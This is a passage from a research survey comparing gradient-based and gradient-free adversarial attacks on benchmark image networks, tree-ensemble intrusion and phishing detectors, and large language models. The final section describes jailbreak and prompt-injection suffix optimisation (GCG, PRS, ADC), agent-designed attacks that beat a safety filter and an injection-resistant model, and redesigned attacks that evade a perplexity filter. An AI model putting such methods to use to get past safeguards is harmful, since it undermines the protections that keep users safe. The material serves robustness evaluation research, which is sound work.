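The networks come from NAS-Bench-201, a collection made for research on automated network design. They share an overall structure and differ only in a small repeated block, called a cell. Each cell has six connections, each of which can be a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a direct copy of its input, or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but some are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct networks.

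Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), attacked three versions of each network, one trained on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 (16×16 images from 120 classes). None had adversarial training. They used FGSM at 11 L-infinity budgets, and PGD, APGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack at seven budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. PGD ran for 40 steps, APGD for 100 steps and Square Attack for 5,000 iterations.

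They show the Kendall correlations between attacks as a coloured grid without printed values. They conclude that rankings agree more between different budgets of the same attack than between different attacks, and that different architectures seem to be susceptible to different attacks.

They searched the CIFAR-10 networks with several algorithms, first for the highest accuracy on unaltered images and then for the highest under FGSM at 1/255. The table shows the average results of 100 runs of local search, which explores small changes to a cell. The last row gives the best result any network achieved under each attack, so its figures can come from different networks.

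| How the network was chosen | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on unaltered images | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% |
| Highest accuracy under FGSM | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% |
| Best network for each attack | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% |

The four attacks do not rank the networks identically. The networks chosen with FGSM are within 0.2 points of the best under FGSM, but almost 11 points below the best under PGD and 31 points below it under APGD. A developer who chose a network by its FGSM accuracy would therefore miss one that is far more resistant to APGD, although both attacks are gradient-based.

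The shortfall under Square Attack is only about 4 points, but it is almost the same for networks chosen without any attack, so it does not show that Square Attack agrees better with FGSM. Choosing by FGSM instead of by ordinary accuracy closes 40% of the gap to the best network under PGD and 13% under APGD, but none of it under Square Attack. The pattern is the same for the other three search algorithms. Across all four, choosing by FGSM raised accuracy by 4.5 to 7.8 points under PGD and by 2.1 to 4.5 points under APGD, while accuracy under Square Attack changed by between −0.7 and +0.3 points. These Square Attack results do not support Jung and colleagues' statement that robustness to all the attacks improved.

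There is some sign that gradient-based and gradient-free attacks give different results, and results also differ greatly among the gradient-based attacks. Both findings concern networks near the top of one ranking and may not hold for the several thousand others.

In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) tried to predict the accuracy of every network in the collection under attack at 1/255, using 15 quick measurements, most of which need no training. On CIFAR-10, the predictions explained 88% of the variation in accuracy under FGSM, 65% under PGD, 66% under APGD and 75% under Square Attack. On ImageNet16-120, the figures were 65%, 84%, 87% and 76%. On both datasets, the PGD and APGD figures were close to each other, the FGSM figure was furthest from them, and the Square Attack figure was in between. This fits the idea that FGSM measures something different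 from the iterative attacks, but two attacks could be equally predictable and still rank the networks differently.

### The same networks after adversarial training

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, trained all 6,466 architectures again on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. They used three random seeds on each of the three datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours, and called the resulting benchmark NAS-RobBench-201. The table compares its Spearman correlations on CIFAR-10 with those for the networks that Jung and colleagues attacked. Both attacks use a budget of 8/255.

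| Accuracies compared | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 0.998 | 0.487 |
| Unaltered images and FGSM | 0.989 | 0.891 |
| Unaltered images and PGD | 0.985 | 0.322 |

If the accuracies roughly follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.998 means that FGSM and PGD put about 98% of pairs of networks in the same order. A correlation of 0.487 corresponds to about 67%, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings from two attacks of the same class can therefore match almost perfectly on one set of networks and poorly on another set with the same architectures.

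The value of 0.998 needs some caution, because accuracy on unaltered images produces nearly the same ranking without any attack. Some architectures are simply poor, for example because their cells contain few useful connections, and they do badly on every test. A partial correlation estimates how far two attacks agree beyond what ordinary accuracy explains. With F for FGSM, P for PGD and C for accuracy on unaltered images, it is

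$$r_{FP\cdot C}=\frac{r_{FP}-r_{FC}\,r_{PC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FC}^2)(1-r_{PC}^2)}} .$$

This gives about 0.93 after adversarial training and 0.47 after ordinary training. The contrast between the two sets of networks therefore remains.

The choice of attack also had little practical effect on the adversarially trained networks. When Wu and colleagues ran local search, the chosen networks averaged 48.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, whether the search used FGSM or PGD. A search that used only unaltered images reached 47.8%.

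### Why FGSM and PGD disagree after ordinary training

One possible reason is that PGD pushes accuracies too close to zero to rank the networks reliably. Networks chosen for ordinary accuracy already fell below 19% under APGD at 1/255, and the ordinary ResNet-18 that Boytsov and colleagues attacked with PGD at 8/255 fell to 0%. If one network classifies 20 of 10,000 attacked images correctly and another classifies 25, the difference is about what chance alone would produce. By contrast, after adversarial training, accuracies under FGSM range from about 40% to 70% at the smaller of Wu and colleagues' two budgets, with a sampling error of only about half a percentage point.

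In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored each of 326 ImageNet models by the geometric mean of its accuracies under FGSM and PGD, divided by its accuracy on unaltered images. When they replaced this score with one based on AutoAttack, the average fell from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.64.

But some models in that study changed rank because FGSM and PGD had greatly overestimated their robustness. For 19 architectures, a training recipe with 600 passes through the data raised the average FGSM–PGD score from 0.12 to 0.47, close to the 0.52 of a group of adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, the networks trained this way scored 0.05 and the adversarially trained group scored 0.68. This looks more like gradient masking than random reordering near zero. AutoAttack includes both gradient-based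 attacks and the gradient-free Square Attack, so the scores do not show which kind exposed the error. The adversarially trained group also scored higher under the stronger attack, which suggests that AutoAttack had a smaller budget.

Accuracies near zero cannot fully explain why attacks disagree on the NAS-Bench-201 networks. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the networks in the search table kept 41% to 59% accuracy under PGD, yet those chosen with FGSM were still almost 11 points below the best.

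PGD may have been weak. On the networks chosen for ordinary accuracy, it left accuracy 22 points higher than APGD did at the same budget. In Croce and Hein's tests of defended networks, the average gap between APGD and the best fixed-step PGD was less than one point when both used the same loss. For their version of PGD, Jung and colleagues cite a paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, which also describes a variant that pushes each image towards its least likely class. That variant would measure how hard it is to reach a distant class, so it could rank networks differently. Lukasik and colleagues, two of whom helped build the dataset, write the attack's formula with the correct label instead, so the attack code is needed to confirm which version produced the results.

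The step size is another possible cause. Lukasik and colleagues give it as 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033, without saying whether this is a change in pixel value or a fraction of the budget. If it is a change in pixel value, it is larger than any budget PGD was given, and at small budgets every step would move each value to one of its limits. If it is a fraction, each step is one thirtieth of the budget. A value that starts at the original picture then needs a net 30 steps in one direction to reach the edge of the budget, so no more than five of the 40 steps can go the wrong way.

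Networks chosen with FGSM fall 31 points short under APGD, probably because FGSM takes one step and APGD takes many. This difference matters most when the loss curves sharply. Even if PGD was badly configured, that would not explain the shortfall. On the ordinary networks chosen for accuracy, accuracy was 45 points higher under FGSM at 1/255 than under APGD. On the most robust adversarially trained network, accuracy was 53.7% under FGSM and 48.2% under PGD, a gap of 5.5 points at a budget eight times as large. Adversarial training seems to keep the first gradient useful across the whole budget, so one step and many steps cause mostly the same images to be misclassified.

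Another result from Jung and colleagues supports this account. They measured how strongly each network's outputs respond to tiny changes in the input. This measure correlated well with rankings under FGSM, but for the other attacks, especially APGD, it did so only at small budgets. When the budget is tiny, every good attack measures roughly the same slope. At larger budgets, the iterative attacks also reflect the curvature of the loss, which FGSM doesn't use.

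Even so, adversarial training both made the loss more linear and raised accuracies from near zero, and Wu and colleagues also used a different PGD attack, with 20 steps of ε/8. Comparing the FGSM and PGD rankings of the ordinary networks at 1/255 would separate these effects better, because their PGD accuracy at that ε is similar to that of the adversarially trained networks at 8/255.

### Square Attack on adversarially trained networks

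The main gap in this evidence is that NAS-RobBench-201 does not rank architectures separately under Square Attack. Wu and colleagues tested every network with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, but the accuracy of such networks under the full AutoAttack suite mostly reflects its gradient-based attacks.

Croce and Hein's results allow a comparison on a much smaller scale. For the five ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier, APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the targeted DLR loss and Square Attack all give the same order, so τ is 1 for every pair of attacks. Adding the three networks with masked gradients changes the values:

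| Attacks compared, eight networks | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with targeted DLR | 0.07 |
| Square Attack and APGD with targeted DLR | 0.50 |
| Square Attack and APGD with cross-entropy | 0.57 |

When the comparison includes networks with masked gradients, Square Attack agrees better with either version of APGD than the two versions agree with each other. Eight networks cannot give typical values, especially when three were included because they mislead attacks. Perfect agreement on five networks from different defence papers also does not guarantee agreement on thousands of similar designs, where many neighbours in the ranking differ by a fraction of a point.

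Few such rankings exist, perhaps because they take so much computation. In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) describe the computation needed to search for robust architectures as prohibitive, because so many networks must be trained. Adding Square Attack to an existing benchmark would take less computation, and anyone with the trained weights could do it. On a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack would need at most about 5 million forward passes per network, whereas the adversarial training took about 20 million forward and 20 million backward passes.

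## Evidence from tree ensembles and tabular data

Many fraud, spam and intrusion detectors work on tables of measurements rather than images, and often use ensembles of decision trees. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. A boosted ensemble such as XGBoost sums their outputs, and trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Neither kind of ensemble gives an attacker a useful gradient, so attacks on them are either gradient-free or transferred from another model. Tree ensembles are therefore useful for studying how much gradient-free attacks differ.

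### Why a tree's gradient is zero

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed number. Suppose a phishing detector adds the outputs of two small trees and flags a web page if the total is positive.

| Tree | Output at or below the threshold | Output above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 if a ≤ 0.20 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 if b ≤ 0.10 | −0.5 |

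A phishing page with a = 0.05 and b = 0.05 scores 0.9. Raising a to 0.0501 leaves the score at 0.9, so the derivative and the small finite difference are both exactly zero, and the same holds for b. Raising a just past 0.20 lowers the score to −0.1, and the page escapes detection. Raising b just past 0.10, the nearer threshold, lowers the score only to 0.1, so the page is still detected.

As with the one-pixel model, success depends on the step size. ZOO's usual step of 0.0001 would detect a slope only if the page were very close to a threshold, but a step of 0.2 would find the right direction. Real ensembles have far more thresholds (200 trees of depth 6 can contain 12,600), so even small steps sometimes cross one.

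### Security classifiers under three gradient-free attacks

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026), Rajhans and Khawarey attacked random forests and XGBoost models trained on four security datasets. One describes web pages by 48 features of their addresses and structure. The other three describe network traffic. UNSW-NB15 has 43 features, NF-ToN-IoT has 10, and HIKARI-2021, which covers encrypted traffic, has 83. The researchers rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacks change each feature by up to 0.3 (an L-infinity limit).

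Their robustness index is the average accuracy over the whole range of budgets:

$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon .$$

A model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 98% to zero would have an index of 0.49. The table lists accuracy without an attack, then the index under each attack.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
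|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
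| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

The XGBoost phishing detector appears almost perfectly robust under ZOO, but Square Attack lowers its index by a further 0.618. XGBoost also appears safer than the random forest on all four datasets under ZOO, while Square Attack reverses that order on every dataset except UNSW-NB15.

ZOO failed despite using more queries than Square Attack. It used 20 queries for each feature plus 20 more, or 980 per phishing page at each budget, while Square Attack used 150. Rajhans and Khawarey also varied the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200, re-estimating the whole gradient at each step. XGBoost's index on the phishing data stayed at 0.920 throughout, even at 200 steps, which took 9,800 queries. On UNSW-NB15, measuring all the features instead of 12% of them lowered the index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

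They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's flat outputs. However, these tests varied the number of queries but not the distance between the inputs that ZOO compares, and that distance determines the result in the two-tree example. Square Attack's advantage here probably comes from its large steps, since squares have no special meaning in a table of features.

ZOO does better against the random forests. The researchers attribute this to averaging, but an average of trees is still flat between thresholds. Tree depth may matter more. Their forests had up to 4,095 splits per tree on the phishing data, compared with 63 for XGBoost, so a small step is more likely to cross a threshold. They also suggest that ZOO works better with fewer features, but its lowest index on a random forest came from HIKARI-2021, the dataset with the most features.

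A model's index under ZOO can fall even when the model improves. After the researchers retrained the XGBoost phishing detector with Square Attack examples, its index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. The rise under Square Attack may overstate the improvement, because the detector was retrained on examples from the same attack.

The index values in the table come from single runs on 300 records per model, or 120 for HopSkipJump. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost is better supported. Over five random seeds, it averaged between 0.534 and 0.575 on each dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. HopSkipJump's results are harder to interpret because the attack ran for only eight iterations with 20 direction samples each, far fewer queries than its inventors used in most of their tests.

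### CARE: twelve attacks on security models

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, ran six gradient-based and six gradient-free attacks on 12 intrusion detectors trained on the CICIDS2017 network dataset. The gradient-based attacks could not run on the tree models. The table gives the success rates of the gradient-free attacks. ZOSGD and ZOAda, like ZOO and NES, estimate gradients from scores.

| Attack | One decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network (MLP) |
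|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 99.74% | 13.69% | 21.96% | 2.32% |
| NES | 33.85% | 37.72% | 79.84% | 65.63% |
| ZOSGD | 33.85% | 37.72% | 72.60% | 84.75% |
| ZOAda | 62.27% | 37.72% | 63.30% | 85.97% |
| Boundary Attack | 99.74% | 97.93% | 87.86% | 65.12% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.74% | 97.93% | 97.67% | 76.56% |

HopSkipJump's large lead over ZOO on the ensembles is not a fair comparison of algorithms because the two attacks had different budgets. HopSkipJump and the other attack that uses only labels had an L1 budget of 1, so their changes to all features could add up to 1. ZOO and the other three attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.05, which limits the change to each feature. An L1 attacker can move one feature by 1 and cross a threshold that a change of 0.05 would not reach.

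Although the first four attacks had the same budget, their success rates on XGBoost ranged from 22% to 80%. ZOO measures one feature at a time, while NES changes all of them together. If a small step in one feature has a 1% chance of crossing a threshold, a step in 80 features has about a 55% chance of crossing at least one. NES can therefore get some information from a model even when ZOO measures no change in its output.

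Flat outputs cannot explain all of ZOO's results. A single tree's output is as flat as an ensemble's, yet ZOO succeeded on almost every record against a single tree. ZOO also failed on the MLP, an ordinary neural network with useful gradients, on which FGSM reached 99.48% with the same budget. Zhang, Liu and Dong suggest that ZOO suits a single tree because both use one feature at a time. The MLP result points to a weak implementation or too few queries, so *CARE* only partly supports the July 2026 explanation.

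Gradient-based attacks can still be used against tree ensembles indirectly, by computing the adversarial examples on another model. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) computes FGSM and PGD examples on a convolutional network and feeds them to a random forest. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks computed on large pre-trained models for tables also transfer to random forests and XGBoost. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) reports isolated cases in vehicle network tests where attacks, especially PGD, evaded tree models more than 90% of the time.

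### Neural networks on tabular data

Settings can matter just as much for gradient-based attacks. When Rajhans and Khawarey also attacked a small neural network, FGSM appeared stronger than PGD. On the phishing data, the index was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD; on UNSW-NB15, it was 0.692 and 0.733, respectively. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, while FGSM could use the full budget of 0.30.

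Their later test of step sizes on UNSW-NB15 fits this explanation. FGSM's index in that test was 0.713.

| PGD step | Farthest that ten steps can reach | Index under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | the full budget | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | the full budget | 0.674 |

PGD beat FGSM only with the two step sizes that let it use the whole perturbation budget. The researchers attribute its failure at the other step sizes to repeated projection on rescaled tabular data, but projection only moves a feature back to the edge of the budget after it overshoots, so it cannot stop the feature from reaching the edge. They recommend a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. A feature then reaches the edge only if every step moves it in the same direction, so a larger step would be safer.

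The anomaly first appeared in their conference paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), where accuracy on phishing data at the largest budget was 30% under FGSM and about 72% under PGD. It also reports an index of 0.92 under PGD for a network that was 73% accurate on unaltered records. Average accuracy under a working attack should not exceed accuracy without one, so the paper's figures should be treated with caution.

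These attacks could produce records that cannot exist. They could change a byte count without changing the packet count that limits it, or give a yes-or-no feature a value of 0.15. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) required attacks on five kinds of neural network for tabular data to follow rules that exclude such records. Their gradient-based attack, CAPGD, adapts APGD by subtracting a penalty from the loss for each broken rule and repairing some features after each step. They compared it with MOEVA, a gradient-free genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies a set of altered records and keeps those that best balance causing misclassification, staying close to the original record and following the rules.

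Neither attack was always stronger. On hospital data, CAPGD reduced accuracy more than MOEVA did on all five networks. On botnet traffic data, where 360 rules link the features, CAPGD never succeeded, while MOEVA reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to 0% and another's from 95.1% to 40.8%. Across all the datasets, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where MOEVA failed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 where CAPGD failed.

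This is some of the clearest evidence that gradient-based and gradient-free attacks can find different failures. Validity rules, rather than masked gradients, may be what hinders the gradient-based attacks here. But a better gradient-based attack might close the gap. On a phishing dataset, a network kept 91.9% accuracy under an older gradient-based attack and 10.9% under CAPGD, a newer one.

### Exact attacks on trees

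The thresholds in a tree ensemble divide the input space into boxes, and the score is constant within each box. The two-tree detector has four boxes, so an evaluator can check them all and confirm that the smallest successful change moves a by just over 0.15. A large ensemble has too many boxes to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that even deciding whether any input gets a particular label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

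They nevertheless found exact answers for practical models by writing the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold has a yes-or-no variable, and each leaf has a variable of its own. Constraints select exactly one leaf per tree, make the leaves agree with the thresholds and require the total score to give the wrong label. A solver then finds the smallest change to the input that meets these constraints. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that later solvers can also check whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget. They return an example, prove that none exists or time out.

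Kantchelian and colleagues also developed a faster approximate attack based on finite differences. For each feature, it calculates how much the score would change if the value moved to each interval between thresholds. In the two-tree example, raising a past 0.20 lowers the score by 1.0 and raising b past 0.10 lowers it by 0.8, so the attack would change a. Finite differences can therefore work on trees if the steps are long enough to cross thresholds.

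In tests on handwritten 2s and 6s, boosted trees and random forests were the easiest models to fool. Part of the gap between them and the neural network may come from the attacks, because the tests used an exact search on the trees but only PGD on the network.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, designed a faster attack that starts from a misclassified input and moves to misclassified boxes closer and closer to the original, changing one tree's leaf at a time. They compared it with the exact method and with three attacks that do not use the tree structure: Cube, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. Cube, by two of Square Attack's inventors, is a random search similar to Square Attack that changes a few features at a time. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use only labels. The table gives the average L-infinity change each attack needed against boosted trees.

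| Dataset | Exact | Leaf by leaf | Cube | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| MNIST, robust training | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.389 | 0.513 |

On the ordinary MNIST model, Cube's changes were four times as large as necessary, and HopSkipJump's were more than eight times as large. Label-based attacks such as HopSkipJump can get stuck because a tree ensemble's decision boundary is shaped like a staircase, and reaching a closer step may require first moving away from the original input. They also had only one starting point each, while Cube and the leaf-by-leaf attack had 20. But Cube did worst on the small breast cancer model, so random search does not always outperform label-based attacks.

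The exact and leaf-by-leaf attacks are gradient-free because they use no derivatives, but they need full access to the trees. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats the exact method as the strongest white-box attack. This method can be slow, taking 375 seconds per image on the ordinary MNIST model, compared with 0.24 seconds for the leaf-by-leaf attack. At 375 seconds each, 300 records would take about 31 hours. Rajhans and Khawarey did not run such an attack, so their models may be even less robust than their Square Attack results suggest.

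The same tree ensemble can look almost perfectly robust or very fragile, depending on which gradient-free attack is used. An evaluator with access to the trees should use an attack that exploits their structure, while an outsider who sees only scores and labels can combine random search with a label-based attack.

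## Evidence from language models

Attacks on language models share a difficulty with attacks on trees, because text does not allow arbitrarily small changes either. A large language model (LLM) reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between two others. Most attacks have one of two aims. A jailbreak gets a chat model to answer a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides an instruction in a document the model is processing for someone else.

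A common method is to add a short suffix to the input and search for tokens that make a chosen reply, the target, more likely. In a jailbreak, the target is usually a willing opening phrase, and the attacker hopes that the model will carry on in the same way. If the target consists of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and $s$ is the suffix, the attack tries to minimise

$$L(s)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid \text{prompt},\,s,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

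The length of the suffix, often 15 to 30 tokens, takes the place of the perturbation budget.

### How a gradient helps to choose a token

Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A 20-token suffix therefore has about 10^90 possible versions, and there are about 640,000 ways to change just one of its tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient-based attack on LLMs, dates from 2023 and narrows down the choice in four steps:

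1. Run one forward and one backward pass to estimate how much each possible swap would change the loss.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists and run the model on each.
4. Make the swap that gives the lowest loss.

The usual version repeats these steps 500 times.

GCG has to test the token swaps because each one is a large jump, and the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current token. Suppose the model represented each token by a single number $e$, and the loss were $(e-1)^2$. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. Based on this slope, the loss should fall by 2 for a token at 1 and by 8 for a token at 4. The actual loss is 0 for the first and 9 for the second. The slope correctly shows that a small increase in $e$ lowers the loss, but choosing between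 the two tokens by slope alone would select the one at 4, which raises it.

Nearly all of GCG's computation goes to testing token swaps. A backward pass is usually estimated to take twice as much computation as a forward pass, so computing one gradient takes as much as three forward passes. Each GCG step also uses 512 forward passes to test swaps, for a total equivalent to 515. A random search with the same computation could test only three more swaps per step, so the gradient is worthwhile if it even slightly improves the selection of swaps to test.

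Continuous relaxation uses the gradient more directly. It replaces each token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and gradually pushes each mixture towards a single token. In the example above, an equal mixture of the tokens at 0 and 2 has a value of 1 and a loss of 0, but either token alone has a loss of 1. An attack can therefore appear to succeed and then fail when each mixture is replaced by a single token. The ADC method makes the mixtures sparser as the model predicts more of the target tokens correctly.

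Random search attacks don't use gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes PRS, which puts the request inside a hand-written template, then tries random changes to suffix tokens to make a target token more likely. For several models, PRS succeeded on every request tested, as judged by GPT-4. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes RAILS, which uses no template. It tests 1,024 random token swaps at a time and continues from the best one.

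### 33 methods with the same computing budget

*Claudini* (2026) investigates whether AI agents can design better attack algorithms. It implements 33 published methods as a starting point for the agents and tests them under the same conditions. Each attack uses a 15-token suffix to try to make a model output ten random tokens. The computing budget is 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOPs). For a 7-billion-parameter model, this allows roughly 290,000 forward passes, or about 550 steps of GCG.

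The table gives the final loss for ten of the methods, averaged over five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A lower loss is better.

| Method | How it searches | Uses gradients | Llama-2-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with LSGM | GCG with rescaled gradients | yes | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| GCG | tested swaps from a gradient shortlist | yes | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| PGD | continuous relaxation | yes | 3.54 | 4.44 |
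| ADC | continuous relaxation | yes | 6.63 | 4.47 |
| LLS | genetic algorithm | no | 8.66 | 10.51 |
| PRS | random search | no | 9.82 | 12.33 |
| RAILS | random search | no | 11.11 | 13.01 |
| BEAST | beam search | no | 11.34 | 13.58 |
| BoN | random alterations | no | 13.59 | 15.73 |
| COLD-Attack | continuous relaxation | yes | 14.61 | 17.77 |

*Claudini* labels only LLS, PRS, RAILS and BoN as gradient-free. It groups BEAST with GCG as a "discrete" method, although elsewhere it cites BEAST as an example of gradient-free search. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time, drawing candidates from the model's predictions and keeping the most promising partial suffixes. It never backpropagates, so it belongs with the gradient-free methods. Its loss is within their range, so reclassifying it does not change the overall comparison.

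The results have 33 entries, which cover 31 of the 33 methods because I-GCG appears in three versions. LLS, the best gradient-free method, ranks 22nd. All 21 entries above it use gradients, but so do seven of those below it. The best gradient-based method beats LLS by 7.3, while the best and worst gradient-based methods differ by 14.5.

The losses also show that the gradient-free methods made little progress. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of about 10.4. On Llama-2-7B, RAILS, BEAST and BoN ended with higher losses than that, and PRS ended just below it. GCG did far better than random search, but its loss of 4.15 still corresponds to a typical probability of less than 2% for each target token, which is far too low to force the target reliably.

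Settings made a large difference too. The researchers automatically searched the settings of 25 methods, with 100 trials each on Qwen-2.5-7B, and report results for 12 of them on all five models. They also let an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 write new attacks. One of its two best designs, v82, combines ADC with a milder version of I-GCG's gradient rescaling.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
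|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.15 | 3.55 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 7.62 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 5.32 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 6.63 | 2.57 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 8.62 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 10.89 | 5.74 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Agent-designed v82 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.27 | 1.85 |

Tuning on Qwen improved GCG on every model, but it improved ADC only on Qwen and made it worse on the other four. No attack was best on every model. Tuned GCG had the lowest loss on Llama-2-7B, and ADC with its original settings had the lowest on Gemma-2-2B. All 12 tuned attacks with reported results use gradients, so the study does not show how much tuning would help random search.

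The agents' designs also did better in more realistic tests. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. With 10^18 FLOPs per attack, the best tuned method made it output a chosen word in 82% of 50 tests, and the best agent-designed attacks did so in all 50. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety filter from OpenAI, the best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests, and an agent's design succeeded on 80%.

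*Claudini* cautions that a low rank on random tokens does not make a method weak. The comparison removes parts that some methods rely on when attacking real safety training. PRS ran without its template, its prepared starting suffixes and its judge. COLD-Attack, which ranked last, kept only one of the three terms in its loss. BoN originally drew independent variations of a request and checked the replies with a judge, but here it had to reduce the loss one change at a time.

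Random targets also allowed an easier solution. The suffix was longer than the target, so it could contain the target, and language models tend to repeat what they have read. Only an agent running GPT-5.5 found this shortcut. On Qwen, it reached a loss of 0.04, the lowest in the study for that model. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison because they were looking for new attack algorithms, not a clever starting suffix. The result still shows that knowing how a model treats text can help an attack more than a better optimiser does.

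### Random search and GCG on real jailbreaks

Random search has sometimes done far better than GCG on harmful requests. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared five attacks using 300 requests and ten open models. They also tested a limit on how unnatural the input may look, based on perplexity, which is high when neighbouring tokens rarely occur together in ordinary text. The limit rejects an input if the perplexity of any run of eight tokens exceeds a threshold, which is set to let through 99.9% of ordinary text.

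The table gives average success rates. The researchers redesigned each attack to respect the limit.

| Attack | How it works | No limit | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | random search inside a template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | tested swaps from a gradient shortlist | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | genetic algorithm that starts from human-written prompts | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | a second LLM rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
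| BEAST | beam search | 10% | 10% |

Without the redesigned attacks, an evaluator would have thought the filter highly effective, because the limit blocked the original PRS completely and held the original GCG to a success rate of 3% or less on every model.

GCG is the only one of the five attacks that needs gradients, and it has the second-highest success rate. The gradient-free attacks' success rates range from 10% to 89%, so the choice among them mattered more than whether an attack used gradients. PRS's large lead does not show that random changes are better than a gradient shortlist, because PRS also begins with a hand-written template and a suffix prepared in advance. In addition, the researchers checked its suffixes at up to ten points in the search and counted a success if any of them worked, but they list no such step in their settings for GCG.

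Boreiko and colleagues measured computation in FLOPs, but each attack followed its own stopping rule, so the budgets were not equal. The count also leaves out the work that went into ready-made text. As they point out, an attacker who looked up an existing jailbreak in a table would appear to have used no computation.

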